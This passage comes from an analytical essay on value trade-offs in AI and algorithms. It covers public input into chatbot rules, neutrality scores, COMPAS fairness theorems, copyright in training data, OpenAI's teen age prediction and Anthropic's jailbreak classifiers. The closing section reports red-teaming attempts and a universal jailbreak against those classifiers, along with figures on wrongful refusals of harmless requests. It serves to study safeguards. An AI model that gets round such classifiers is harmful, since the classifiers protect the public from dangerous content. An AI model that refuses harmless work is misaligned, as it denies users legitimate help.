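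These objections apply more to how the designers used the results than to the search for common ground. A ballot could include "none of these", and a final report could give the arguments that still divided the group. OpenAI recognises that disagreement among its participants reveals value trade-offs that no single default will resolve, and it leaves them for future research.

### Who sets the question

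The sponsors of all three exercises also decided what participants could argue about. In the American exercise, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria chosen with Anthropic. It removed a statement that people with criminal records should not have access to AI, and another that AI should report illegal activity. Huang and colleagues explain that rewriting a list of principles could not make a model report crimes. But who may use a system and whether it should report its users are serious political questions, and the moderators left them out because they didn't fit the training method.

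OpenAI's participants judged answers to prompts the company had selected. Like the college assistant's raters, they could not use a ranking to reject the product itself. The Habermas Machine's designers wrote example questions, used a language model to generate the questions from them, and then removed any that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández observes that one of the examples was about horoscopes rather than, say, the regulation of large technology companies. He accepts that this flaw is separate from the tool itself, since a group could use the tool on its own questions.

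The sponsor still controls the process after the public has answered. OpenAI says it set some proposals aside for reasons of principle or feasibility, and that proposals to change higher-level rules are less likely to succeed. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the work, lists tailored political content and erotica among the changes OpenAI did not adopt.

OpenAI had a good reason for caution. Someone who ranks four answers to one prompt can't see that a permissive rule might allow mass manipulation across millions of conversations. But the same company sells the product, estimates the risk and decides which public preferences to overrule. It didn't check its final proposals with the participants, so they never got to say whether its reasons convinced them.

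### Scoring political balance

A developer can also try to show that a chatbot doesn't favour its makers' politics by giving it a neutrality score, which needs no public participation. Huang and colleagues used OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to American survey questions with those of people from very liberal to very conservative. Both of their models gave answers closer to those of liberals. The model trained on the public's list also scored two to three percentage points lower than the other for every political group, meaning that its answers were less representative of Americans. The researchers think this is because it refused to give an opinion more often, probably because the public's list included principles about being unbiased.

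This result arises because there are several incompatible ideas of balance. Suppose that 70% of a country supports a policy and 30% opposes it. A chatbot that mirrors the population would support the policy in 70% of its answers. One that treats the two sides equally would support it in half, and one that stays out of politics would never take a position. Each chatbot is neutral by its own standard but fails the other two. All three standards also work badly for factual questions. Few people would want a chatbot to give equal space to the claim that NASA faked the moon landing, however many voters believed it.

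OpenAI and Anthropic published their own measures of political even-handedness in October and November 2025. A test with matched requests can reveal what most people would call a fault, such as a chatbot that will write a campaign speech for one party but not for its rival. But the test's designer still has to decide which topics to include, which two positions count as the opposing sides, and whether a refusal counts as balance or as a failure to help.

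A US executive order of July 2025 gave such definitions commercial weight by requiring AI bought by the federal government to be ideologically neutral. Citizens can still disagree about what neutrality means, but a purchasing department needs a definition it can test products against. A supplier that wants the contract has reason to adopt the government's definition, and perhaps to apply it to all its customers if separate versions cost too much. Koenig and Rone (2026) argue in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?* that governments and businesses deliberately shape the values of AI systems and also use those values to send political signals. A neutrality requirement can do both, even though its supporters describe it as taking politics out of the system.

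### Input and authority

Even a perfect record of public opinion would not explain why a company's decision should bind people who disagree with it. Oleart and Palomo Hernández quote the philosopher Daniel Innerarity's view that democracy is legitimate because the people authorise it, rather than because its decisions are good. A company that surveys 1,000 people learns about what they want, but they have not authorised it to decide. They can't make it follow their answers or replace its managers if it doesn't.

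Putting the results to a public vote matters more than the size of the sample. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had only 99 randomly chosen members, about a tenth as many as took part in Anthropic's exercise. Its recommendations carried authority because they went to the whole electorate, and about 66% of voters approved them. Opponents could campaign and vote against them, but nobody could do that with the public's list of principles or the changes to the Model Spec.

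Oleart and Palomo Hernández go further and accuse technology companies of "citizenwashing", or using public participation to cover the pursuit of profit. They don't show that this was the motive in any of the three exercises, and some of the organisers' statements count against this. Huang and colleagues don't claim that their participants represent the will of the American public, and they warn that their method could distract from the need for public input into how AI companies are organised and governed. OpenAI is less modest in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where it says that mechanisms such as collective alignment help "keep humanity in control" of how people use and shape AI. That is a strong claim to base on rankings by 1,000 people, subject to the company's own review.

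Defenders of these exercises can reply that some input is better than none, and the evidence partly supports them. The list written by Anthropic's employees had no specific principle on access for people with disabilities, and the public supplied one. Anthropic and OpenAI also both released their data, so critics can look for groups whose views are hidden by the averages. But improving on no input matters less if a company could have gone further, for example by letting participants vote on the final text.

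A stronger defence is that public deliberation takes a lot of time and money. Wichers describes France's Great National Debate of 2019, which ran for two months and involved about 10,000 town-hall meetings, 21 citizens' assemblies and 1.9 million online contributions. Even then, the online platform mostly gathered opinions, and people did little reasoning together. No developer could repeat this for every rule in a chatbot's instructions. But a developer could reserve discussion for the few conflicts that most divide people in a survey, instead of discarding them for lack of consensus.

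Defenders can also point out that a chatbot has to behave somehow in the meantime. If someone asks it about abortion tonight, even a refusal is a choice. This unavoidability claim is true, but it justifies only a provisional default. It doesn't show that the company must have the last word on that default, or that the default should stay in force once a legislature or some other accountable body is ready to consider it.

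The Japanese party Team Mirai shows how AI can collect opinions and leave the decision to politics. Before the 2026 lower-house election, its chatbot answered more than 38,000 questions and gathered over 6,000 suggestions. Many voters wanted a cut in the consumption tax, but a significant minority worried about the effect on social programmes. The party chose to represent that minority, without needing its chatbot to reconcile the two sides. Nearly 7% of voters supported the party, and those who disagreed could vote for somebody else. But code the party later published contained a list of blocked terms that limited what the chatbot would say on some issues, and Wichers could not establish whether the party had known about those restrictions.

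## How a mathematical trade-off is turned into a conflict between values

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score used in US courts to rate from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was biased against black defendants. ProPublica compared two people arrested for petty theft. A man with two previous armed robberies scored 3, and a woman with four juvenile misdemeanours scored 8. The man later committed grand theft, and the woman did not reoffend.

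Two cases could be due to chance, so the reporters also compared scores with outcomes for 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a score above 4 | 45% | 23% |
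| Of those who reoffended, share with a score of 4 or below | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a score above 4, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica's accusation rests on the second and third rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, relied on the fourth row, where a higher score indicates roughly the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. *Response to ProPublica*, a statement from equivant, the brand that now sells COMPAS, says that ProPublica ignored the groups' different rates of reoffending and that the bias disappears when "the correct classification statistics are used".

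But both sets of statistics are correct. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of wrongly getting a high score (second row), while a judge looking at a high score cares about the chance that it is right (fourth row). By calling one set correct, Northpointe treated a choice between these two concerns as a question of statistical method.

### Why no score could satisfy both sides

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' demands were incompatible. Her argument uses four quantities, each calculated separately for each group:

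- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high risk.

In a group of N people, *p*N reoffend, and the tool correctly rates *p*N(1 − FNR) of them high risk. For every correct high rating there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people whom the tool wrongly rates high risk. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate:

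FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This formula holds however the tool works. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, a tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly rated high risk | 350 | 210 |
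| Wrongly rated high risk | 150 | 90 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

Chouldechova lists three ways to adjust such a tool, each with a drawback. One is to accept the unequal false positive rates in the table. Another is to lower the first group's rate to 13% while keeping PPV at 0.7, but this raises that group's FNR to 0.7, so the tool misses 350 of the group's 500 reoffenders. In the Broward County data, Chouldechova found that equalising false positive rates this way would also raise the FNR for black defendants to about 0.7.

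The third way is to let PPV differ, which she thinks may be best in some cases. One version raises the second group's false positive rate to 30%. This makes both error rates equal across the groups, but the tool wrongly rates 120 more people in the second group high risk without benefiting anyone in the first. A high rating would also mean a 70% chance of reoffending in the first group and 50% in the second, so a judge who knew this would have a reason to consider the defendant's group.

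*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for scores that express a probability. Such a score can meet three conditions at once only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly. The first condition, calibration within groups, means that 60% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.6 reoffend. The second, balance for the negative class, means that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups. The third, balance for the positive class, means the same for reoffenders.

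The proof needs little more than school algebra. Calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate. Let *x* be the average score of non-reoffenders and *y* that of reoffenders, which the two balance conditions make the same in both groups. A group with base rate *p* then has to satisfy:

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the equations are 0.5*x* + 0.5*y* = 0.5 and 0.7*x* + 0.3*y* = 0.3. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, so every non-reoffender scores 0 and every reoffender scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

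### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies to judges as much as to software, because the proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced. A court that drops COMPAS and asks judges to estimate the risk themselves faces the same conflict, which behaves like a true dilemma for whoever designs or assigns the scores.

A government has more options, because policing and social policy can change the base rates, which are fixed in the theorem. The theorem also doesn't determine which condition to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly decline to recommend one. Someone who gives up calibration can have both kinds of balance. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect, but the theorem as stated includes no number for "nearly".

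The theorem concerns conflicts between several definitions of fairness. It doesn't establish that fairness reduces accuracy, although people often discuss the two ideas together. Whether a model that meets one definition has to predict less well depends on the data and on which models the developers try.

Guidance for developers often assumes that such trade-offs exist. In *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024) write that applying ethical principles "inevitably leads to various tensions and trade-offs". They advise organisations to identify these tensions early, decide which values have priority, and document why. In one of their examples, a bank checks customers' identities by voice, and adding face images raises accuracy by 10% but reduces privacy. A diagram in the paper helps the bank choose between these two designs, but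 it doesn't show whether a third, such as a physical security key, would serve both values. One approach they review does require that no morally preferable alternative exists, but developers have to judge for themselves whether they have met this requirement.

### Equally accurate models

In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) uses the term "direct correspondence" for the assumption behind such guidance, that a trade-off between two properties of a model is also a trade-off between two values. He examines this assumption for the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability (how well people can understand a model).

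His analysis begins with all the models that a developer could train. Some are nearly as good as the best one. Fazelpour defines the set of accurate models as those whose prediction error is at most a small amount, ε, above the lowest possible. A second set contains the models that meet some further constraint, such as similar error rates for two groups. The constraint has a real cost in accuracy only if no model belongs to both sets. Here are four invented models for one task:

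| Model | Accuracy | Gap between groups' false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 12 points |
| 2 | 79.6% | 3 points |
| 3 | 79.2% | 9 points |
| 4 | 76.0% | 1 point |

If ε is one point, models 1, 2 and 3 are in the accurate set. If the constraint allows a gap of up to five points, models 2 and 4 meet it. Model 2 is in both sets, so the developer can meet the fairness constraint with almost no loss of accuracy. A developer who had trained only models 1 and 4 could honestly report that fairness requires giving up four points of accuracy, but would be wrong. Fazelpour cites research showing that models with similar accuracy can differ a great deal in fairness and interpretability, so nobody should assume that improving either will reduce accuracy before looking for alternative models. US discrimination law can give companies a reason to look for them, because a court may ask whether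 another method would have served the same business aim.

The result also depends on where people set the two limits. If the constraint allows a gap of only two points, model 4 is the only one that meets it, and choosing it does lower accuracy. If the developer reduces ε to 0.2 points, the accurate set shrinks to model 1 and the conflict seems unavoidable again, although the models are the same. Anyone who claims that fairness reduces accuracy therefore needs to state both limits and how many models the developer tried.

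### When a loss in the model is not a loss in values

Sometimes no model belongs to both sets. Fazelpour argues that even then, people may not have to give up either value, because of what the model measures, how people use it, and what happens over time.

The first reason concerns validity, which is whether the quantities in the model measure what people care about. A health system used past spending to identify the patients who most needed care. Spending was a particularly poor measure of need for black patients, partly because of injustice. If a black patient and a white patient are equally ill but the system has spent less on the black patient, a model that predicts spending accurately will rank the black patient lower. Making the model treat the two groups alike would make it less accurate at predicting spending. But spending was only a stand-in for need, and a better measure of illness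 could improve both fairness and the accuracy that doctors care about.

COMPAS may have the same weakness, since the Broward County data record arrests, and many offenders are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from the other, the base rates of 51% and 39% are wrong, and so are the error rates calculated from them. The theorem would still apply if the true base rates differed, but nobody can measure the size of the conflict directly from arrest records.

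The second reason concerns composition, which is how a model combines with the people who use it. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 diagnoses right, but its ten mistakes look so plausible that a doctor catches only two. Another gets 85 right, but the doctor can follow how it reaches its diagnoses and so catches 12 of its 15 mistakes. If the doctor doesn't overrule any correct diagnoses, the team gets 92 right with the first model and 97 with the second. Fazelpour cites studies in which designers gave up some of a model's accuracy to help experts predict its behaviour or combine its output with their own knowledge. Sacrificing some of a model's accuracy for interpretability can therefore make the final decisions more accurate.

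Components that each meet a fairness standard may produce an unfair system when combined, and the biases of a model and a human decision-maker may add up or cancel out. A company could exploit this by shipping a biased model and promising that human reviewers will correct it. The company would be claiming without evidence that the problem is solvable, and an auditor would find the claim hard to check because, according to Fazelpour, current documentation doesn't show how people and AI systems work together.

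The third reason is that effects can change over time. A team might update a model so that it makes fewer mistakes overall but makes new ones in cases where its users had learned to trust it. The users may then make worse decisions than before, or stop using the model. A smaller improvement that fits their expectations could lead to more accurate decisions in the long run. The effects of fairer hiring may also change over time. Research on workplaces suggests that making a very homogeneous team more diverse can reduce its performance at first, while a team that is already fairly diverse tends to benefit, so an early loss may lead to a lasting gain.

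An apparent gain in fairness can also become a loss over time. If a lender equalises approval rates by giving loans to disadvantaged people who can't repay them, the defaults damage their credit records and may leave them worse off than a refusal would have. Fazelpour therefore allows that fairness may have drawbacks, but denies that anyone can work out how large they are from the model alone.

### How large the costs are

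These arguments show that a trade-off could be small or absent, but finding out whether it is requires measurement. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) measured it for four programmes that had too little money to help everyone.

| Programme | Whom or what the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
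| Mental health outreach, Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of going back to jail | White and non-white people |
| Housing inspections, San Jose, California | Buildings likely to have serious violations | Richer and poorer areas |
| School support, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out | Students too old for their grade, and others |
| Classroom crowdfunding, US | 1,000 projects at risk of getting no funding | Richer and poorer schools |

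The first three came from work with public agencies, and the researchers devised the fourth from public data. They measured fairness by recall, the share of the people in need whom the programme reaches. Before any correction, recall was unequal in all four cases: it was 50% higher for white people in the mental health programme, and the gap reached 250% in the school programme. The researchers then used past data to choose a separate cut-off score for each group that would equalise recall without lengthening the list, and tested these cut-offs on later data. Fairness improved substantially. Precision, the share of those selected who were at risk, changed by no more than one percentage point in any programme.

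Precision probably falls so little because the correction affects only people near the cut-off. Suppose 250 of the 500 people on a list will go back to jail. Replacing 50 people who have a 45% chance of going back with 50 who have a 40% chance loses 2.5 correct selections on average, which lowers precision from 50% to 49.5%.

This is strong evidence against assuming that fairness always greatly reduces accuracy, but it covers a fairly narrow set of cases. People selected by these programmes get help, whereas a high COMPAS score can keep someone in jail, and Rodolfa and colleagues say that punitive uses call for a different measure. They equalised only one error rate, so their result doesn't conflict with the theorem. Separate cut-offs also mean that two people with the same score may be treated differently because of their group. Some people will think that unfair, and the precision figures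 can't show whether it is. Sanderson and colleagues also cite evidence that fairness can reduce accuracy considerably.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues address the theorem more directly in *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023). They argue that practitioners rarely need error rates to be exactly equal, and may be satisfied with a difference of two, five or even ten percentage points. They report, based on experiments with five real datasets, that many models can roughly equalise FPR, FNR and PPV together within such a margin, even when base rates differ moderately. Chouldechova had noticed something similar in the COMPAS data, where letting PPV differ by as little as five points allowed a large range of error rates.

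The size of the allowed margin matters for the two groups with base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. With a margin of ten points, the tool could have a PPV of 0.75 and an FNR of 0.35 for the first group, and a PPV of 0.65 and an FNR of 0.25 for the second. The formula then gives false positive rates of 22% and 17%, so the groups differ by no more than ten points on all three measures. With a margin of five points around the original values, the false positive rates still differ by more than ten points. The formula shows only that a combination is arithmetically possible, and a developer still has to find a model that achieves it on real data.

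The choice of margin is also a value judgement. Broward County had 1,795 black defendants who didn't reoffend, so five percentage points in their false positive rate amount to about 90 people. The result also depends on whether people compare rates by subtracting or by dividing. Bell and colleagues find that feasible models can become more common when the programme selects fewer people. If the tool in the earlier example caught only 5% of reoffenders in each group, with PPV still at 0.7, its false positive rates would be 2.1% and 0.9%. The difference is about one point, which is within almost any margin, but a non-reoffender in the first group is still 2.3 times as likely as one in the second to get a wrong high rating, the same ratio as before. A company could accurately report the difference, and a newspaper could accurately report the ratio.

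### Whether the theorem narrows the choice of reforms

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, argues for "substantive algorithmic fairness", which considers the policies and social conditions around a decision as well as the decision itself. He worries that people who treat the theorem as the whole problem will spend their effort choosing between error rates and stop asking what else could change. Fazelpour similarly thinks it is a serious error to accept the trade-off as a fact and deliberate only about which point on the Pareto frontier to pick.

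One of Chouldechova's own results shows what this leaves out. She considers a rule that gives people rated high risk a longer penalty than people rated low risk. Among people who don't reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the two groups is:

(longer penalty − shorter penalty) × (FPR of first group − FPR of second group)

The theorem limits what designers can do about the difference in error rates, but legislators and judges decide what happens to people who are rated high risk. In the ProPublica data, the false positive rates for black and white defendants differ by 21.4 percentage points. If a high rating adds 30 days in jail, black defendants who don't reoffend spend on average 6.4 more days there than white ones. If it adds five days, the difference is 1.1 days, with the same scores and error rates. If a high rating leads to an offer of treatment instead, as in Johnson County,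 a false positive may even be a benefit. These options would be left out of a debate about which error rate COMPAS should equalise.

Defenders of the theorem can reply that someone still has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept, as long as base rates differ and courts treat some defendants more harshly because of predicted risk. Shorter penalties reduce the harm but don't make the criteria compatible, and a judge with a bail hearing tomorrow can't wait for social reform to change the base rates. Chouldechova also warns against abandoning data-driven tools because of bad headlines, since a large body of research finds them more accurate than professional judgement.

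Widening the question creates new conflicts. Shorter detention may mean more crimes by people who would otherwise have been in jail, and the victims of those crimes have a claim to fairness too. Conflicts also remain when fairness is measured by how much a programme benefits each group rather than by error rates. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) proves new impossibility results showing that measures of this kind, which also seem to share one goal, are incompatible.

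Fazelpour accepts that a broader view reveals further trade-offs. For example, involving more people in a system's design can improve its decisions but also delay them. He also questions whether precision is always an advantage. Kleinberg and other co-authors have argued that algorithms let society measure exactly how much of one goal it gives up for another, much as the kidney formula gave patients a number to dispute. Fazelpour replies that organisations sometimes keep a term such as "good applicant" vague on purpose, so that people who disagree about its meaning can still accept a common procedure. Writing the definition down makes it easier to challenge, but it may also end their agreement on the procedure.

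## When companies say a conflict left them no alternative

A developer who claims that fairness lowers accuracy can check by training more models. Companies make similar claims about much larger conflicts, but outsiders can rarely test them. The company may hold most of the evidence, and it may have created the constraint it describes as fixed. OpenAI has said that leading AI models can't be trained without copyrighted work, and that protecting teenagers means compromising on other principles. Anthropic has published figures on the downsides of one safeguard, which show how quickly such a constraint can ease.

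### Training on copyrighted work

In 2023 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, asked about the options for building language models without copyrighted data. OpenAI replied in its *written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024), dated December 2023, that "it would be impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". It argued that copyright covers almost everything people write, including blog posts, forum comments and scraps of software. The one alternative it considered was training only on books and drawings more than a century old, which it said "might yield an interesting experiment" but would not meet the needs of today's citizens.

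Taken literally, the claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't address writers' objection, which was that developers copied text from the internet without asking. Copyright owners can give permission, either to everyone through an open licence or to a developer for a fee. OpenAI was already buying permission. It named licensed data as one of its three sources and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press. The committee had asked about "copyrighted" data, so OpenAI was answering the question as worded. Even so, a reader could easily conclude that a developer must either copy everything or train on Victorian novels. Those novels correspond to design R, the poor option that a manager presents as "the safe alternative".

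Legislatures decide how far copyright extends, and OpenAI can't change that alone. The price of permission depends on bargaining between developers and copyright owners. But OpenAI chose to require that any alternative perform as well as "today's leading AI models", which included its own models trained on the open web.

Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested a better alternative in *The Common Pile v0.1*. They collected eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share it. The collection includes research papers, software, patents, court decisions, encyclopedias, British parliamentary debates and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. People often repost copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant, so the researchers left out sources whose licences they didn't trust.

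They used this text to train two models, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, on one trillion and two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) respectively. Each has seven billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The researchers compared them with models of the same size that other developers had trained on equal amounts of unlicensed text. The first model beat its competitors on more than half of the tests. It was strong on academic knowledge and well ahead at writing code, but fell behind on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. This may be partly because the Common Pile contains little from personal blogs or pages about hobbies and sports. The second model was competitive with Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

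Openly licensed text can therefore produce a useful model, which OpenAI's submission gave no reason to expect. But these models are small, and matching Llama 2 at this size doesn't refute a claim about the leading ones. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most of the same tests. Nobody has shown that openly licensed text could support training on that scale. Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach even two trillion tokens. Their collection is also mostly English and contains no images.

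The difficulty goes beyond quantity. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on every other openly licensed collection, but one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages, did better on most tests. So restricting a developer to open licences probably makes its models somewhat worse, at least at everyday language.

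A developer could fill the gap by paying for more text. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote the training data, even at low wage rates, would cost billions of dollars. This expense is a serious obstacle, but it makes the conflict a dilemma only in practice. A company that calls permission impossible, rather than too expensive, gives people no reason to ask who should pay or whether a slightly worse model would do.

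The Common Pile doesn't give creators everything they want either. Someone who put an essay under an open licence 15 years ago may never have imagined AI training. Many of these licences require users to credit the author, but researchers can't reliably trace a model's output to the texts that influenced it. Leaving a novelist's books out of the training data also doesn't protect the novelist from competition. News Anyway's *Cambridge report finds UK creatives want AI firms forced to disclose training* (2026) describes a survey in which 51% of British novelists thought generative AI was likely to replace their work entirely. Many of them would have the same worry about a chatbot trained with everyone's permission.

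### What the British government did

In December 2024 the British government proposed an exception to copyright that would let AI developers train on any work unless its owner opted out. Of the 10,112 responses to its online survey, 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case and 3% supported the government's proposal, according to News Anyway. People with a stake in the outcome were probably more likely to respond, so these figures don't measure public opinion. Still, the government had very little support to cite.

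The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which had received OpenAI's evidence, also opposed the proposal. Its *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) appeared in early March, and City AM's *Government drops AI copyright opt-out plan after industry backlash* reports that the peers saw "no sound basis" for weakening copyright in this way. Later that month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option". However, Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* explains that the government rejected only a broad exception with no opt-out, and was still considering narrower ones for purposes such as research.

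Kendall also claimed the conflict was solvable. Mondaq's *Where Are We On Copyright And AI In The UK?* reports that she wanted to do what was right for the whole economy rather than choose between the creative industries and the AI sector. The government had good reason to hesitate, since there was no reliable technical way to opt out. But it had no design that served both sides, and until it has one, developers can carry on training while creators wait to learn what they can demand. Ed Newton-Rex, a commentator on AI and intellectual property quoted by Computer Weekly, called the announcement a refusal to decide. Delay may also hold back a solution, since many of the people the Cambridge researcher consulted thought legal uncertainty had stunted the market for licences.

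Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and by the end of the year his government hadn't settled the question. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, gathered more than 10,000 signatures for a law making developers disclose the copyrighted works they use. In response, the government offered only to look at best practice. In October, the chair of the House of Commons culture committee sent a letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), asking which minister was in charge of the subject. As of 3 December, the government hadn't formally ruled out a copyright exception for commercial AI training.

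A developer that says British copyright law makes its models impossible may already avoid that law by training them abroad. *The Manchester Creative Industries AI Summit* (2026), an article by the London law firm Lewis Silkin, notes that the big developers mostly train their models outside Britain. The government has concluded that training in Britain without permission probably infringes copyright at several stages, but it is unclear whether bringing in a model trained elsewhere does so. Getty Images, a photo agency, lost a case on this point against the AI company Stability AI and appealed, and Lewis Silkin doesn't expect a ruling until 2027.

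### Teenagers, adults and age prediction

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), begins *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* with "Some of our principles are in conflict". He thinks conversations with an AI deserve the same kind of protection as conversations with a doctor or lawyer, and he wants adults to be able to use ChatGPT as they like within broad limits. For teenagers, however, he puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom. For example, he thinks ChatGPT should help an adult, but not a teenager, with a story that depicts a suicide.

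Altman presents this conflict as both unavoidable and technically solvable. He claims that the principles collide and someone has to lose, writing that not everyone will agree with OpenAI's decision and that asking some adults for identity documents is "a worthy tradeoff". He also says OpenAI is building a system to estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, which would apply strict rules to teenagers and leave adults alone. The two claims are compatible, because a system can reduce a conflict without removing it. But together they make the policy hard to criticise. OpenAI can answer objections about lost privacy by pointing to the coming technology, and doubts about the technology by pointing to the difficulty of the choice.

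The size of the remaining conflict depends on how often the system gets ages wrong, and the post gives no error rate. Suppose ChatGPT had 900 adult users and 100 teenage users. On a lenient setting, the system might mistake 2% of the adults for teenagers and 30% of the teenagers for adults. On a cautious setting, it might misjudge 10% of each group.

| Setting | Adults under teenage rules | Teenagers under adult rules |
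|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 18 | 30 |
| Cautious | 90 | 10 |

The cautious setting protects 20 more teenagers and restricts 72 more adults. Each of those adults has to accept a chatbot meant for children or give up some privacy to prove their age. Altman says the system will treat users as under 18 when there is doubt, but an engineer still has to decide how much doubt is enough. The system also has to analyse how everybody uses ChatGPT, including adults whose ages it gets right.

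In the post, Altman treats it as fixed that adults and teenagers use the same product and that OpenAI can't tell them apart. OpenAI was responsible for both conditions, because it offered ChatGPT to anyone aged 13 or over before building a way to separate the two groups. It could have made a separate product for teenagers, or kept flirtatious conversation from everyone until it could identify adults. The second option would slightly restrict adults' freedom without reducing anyone's privacy. These options may be worse than the one OpenAI chose, but Altman doesn't discuss them.

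Teen safety goals can also conflict with each other. OpenAI says it will try to contact the parents of a teenager who has suicidal thoughts, and will contact the authorities if it can't reach the parents and harm is imminent. That could save a life, but it could also endanger a teenager whose parents are causing the distress, and others may stop confiding in the chatbot once they know about this policy. OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published on the same day, repeats that teen safety comes before privacy and freedom, but that ranking doesn't help when one way of keeping a teenager safe undermines another.

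At the end of September 2025, OpenAI announced controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and customise how ChatGPT works for them. The youth-safety consultant Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, noted that this was the company's third post on the subject in two weeks. Her title suggests that teen safety is a condition a company should meet before it enters a market, but OpenAI was weighing its principles nearly three years after it launched ChatGPT.

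The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide made a graver version of this criticism in August 2025, when they sued OpenAI, alleging that it had rushed the release of the model he used. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. If the parents are right, the company's earlier decisions helped create the conflict that Altman described a few weeks later. Nussbaum's tragic question is meant to bring out this possibility.

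In January 2026, OpenAI began to introduce the promised age-prediction technology. An adult whom the system mistook for a teenager could regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company, so some adults still had to give up privacy for freedom.

### The falling price of a safeguard

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the drawbacks of protecting a chatbot against jailbreaks. The classifiers are programs that check users' requests and Claude's answers, and block dangerous content such as instructions for making chemical weapons. Anthropic trained them on examples generated from written rules that, for example, allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

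Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the first prototype, and nobody found a single method that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But it refused too many harmless requests, and it needed so much computing that Anthropic doubted it would be practical. At that point, there was good evidence that strong protection would make a chatbot too expensive and annoying to use. Anthropic then published an improved version, and the following year its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* described another.

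| Cost | Improved version, 2025 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |

That is a fall from 38 wrongful refusals to five for every 10,000 harmless requests. Most of the saving came from checking conversations in two stages. A probe first looks for signs of harm in the internal numbers that Claude calculates anyway, so it needs little extra computing. It passes suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, which reads the question and the answer together. Running such a classifier on every conversation had more than halved the number of successful attacks, but it needed 50% more computing. The probe can also be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

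The later system doesn't seem less secure than the 2025 one. In a public trial of the 2025 system, one participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on every question. Testers made 198,000 attempts on the later system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

The comparison is rough, though. The 0.38% was an increase of about 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, too few to rule out chance. The 0.05% comes from a month of use of a newer model, and the 1% was calculated for yet another model. Anthropic also took all of these measurements itself. Still, the extra computing fell from nearly a quarter to about 1%, a drop probably too large for these differences to explain.

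Anthropic changed how it described the 2025 drawbacks. When it introduced the improved version, it wrote that the system had "only minimal additional cost". When it introduced the replacement, it said the same system "came with tradeoffs" and cited the same two figures to show that Claude had become more expensive and more frustrating to use. A company has an incentive to play down a safeguard's drawbacks when defending it and to emphasize them when presenting something better. Because Anthropic published the figures, readers can judge the drawbacks without relying on its descriptions.

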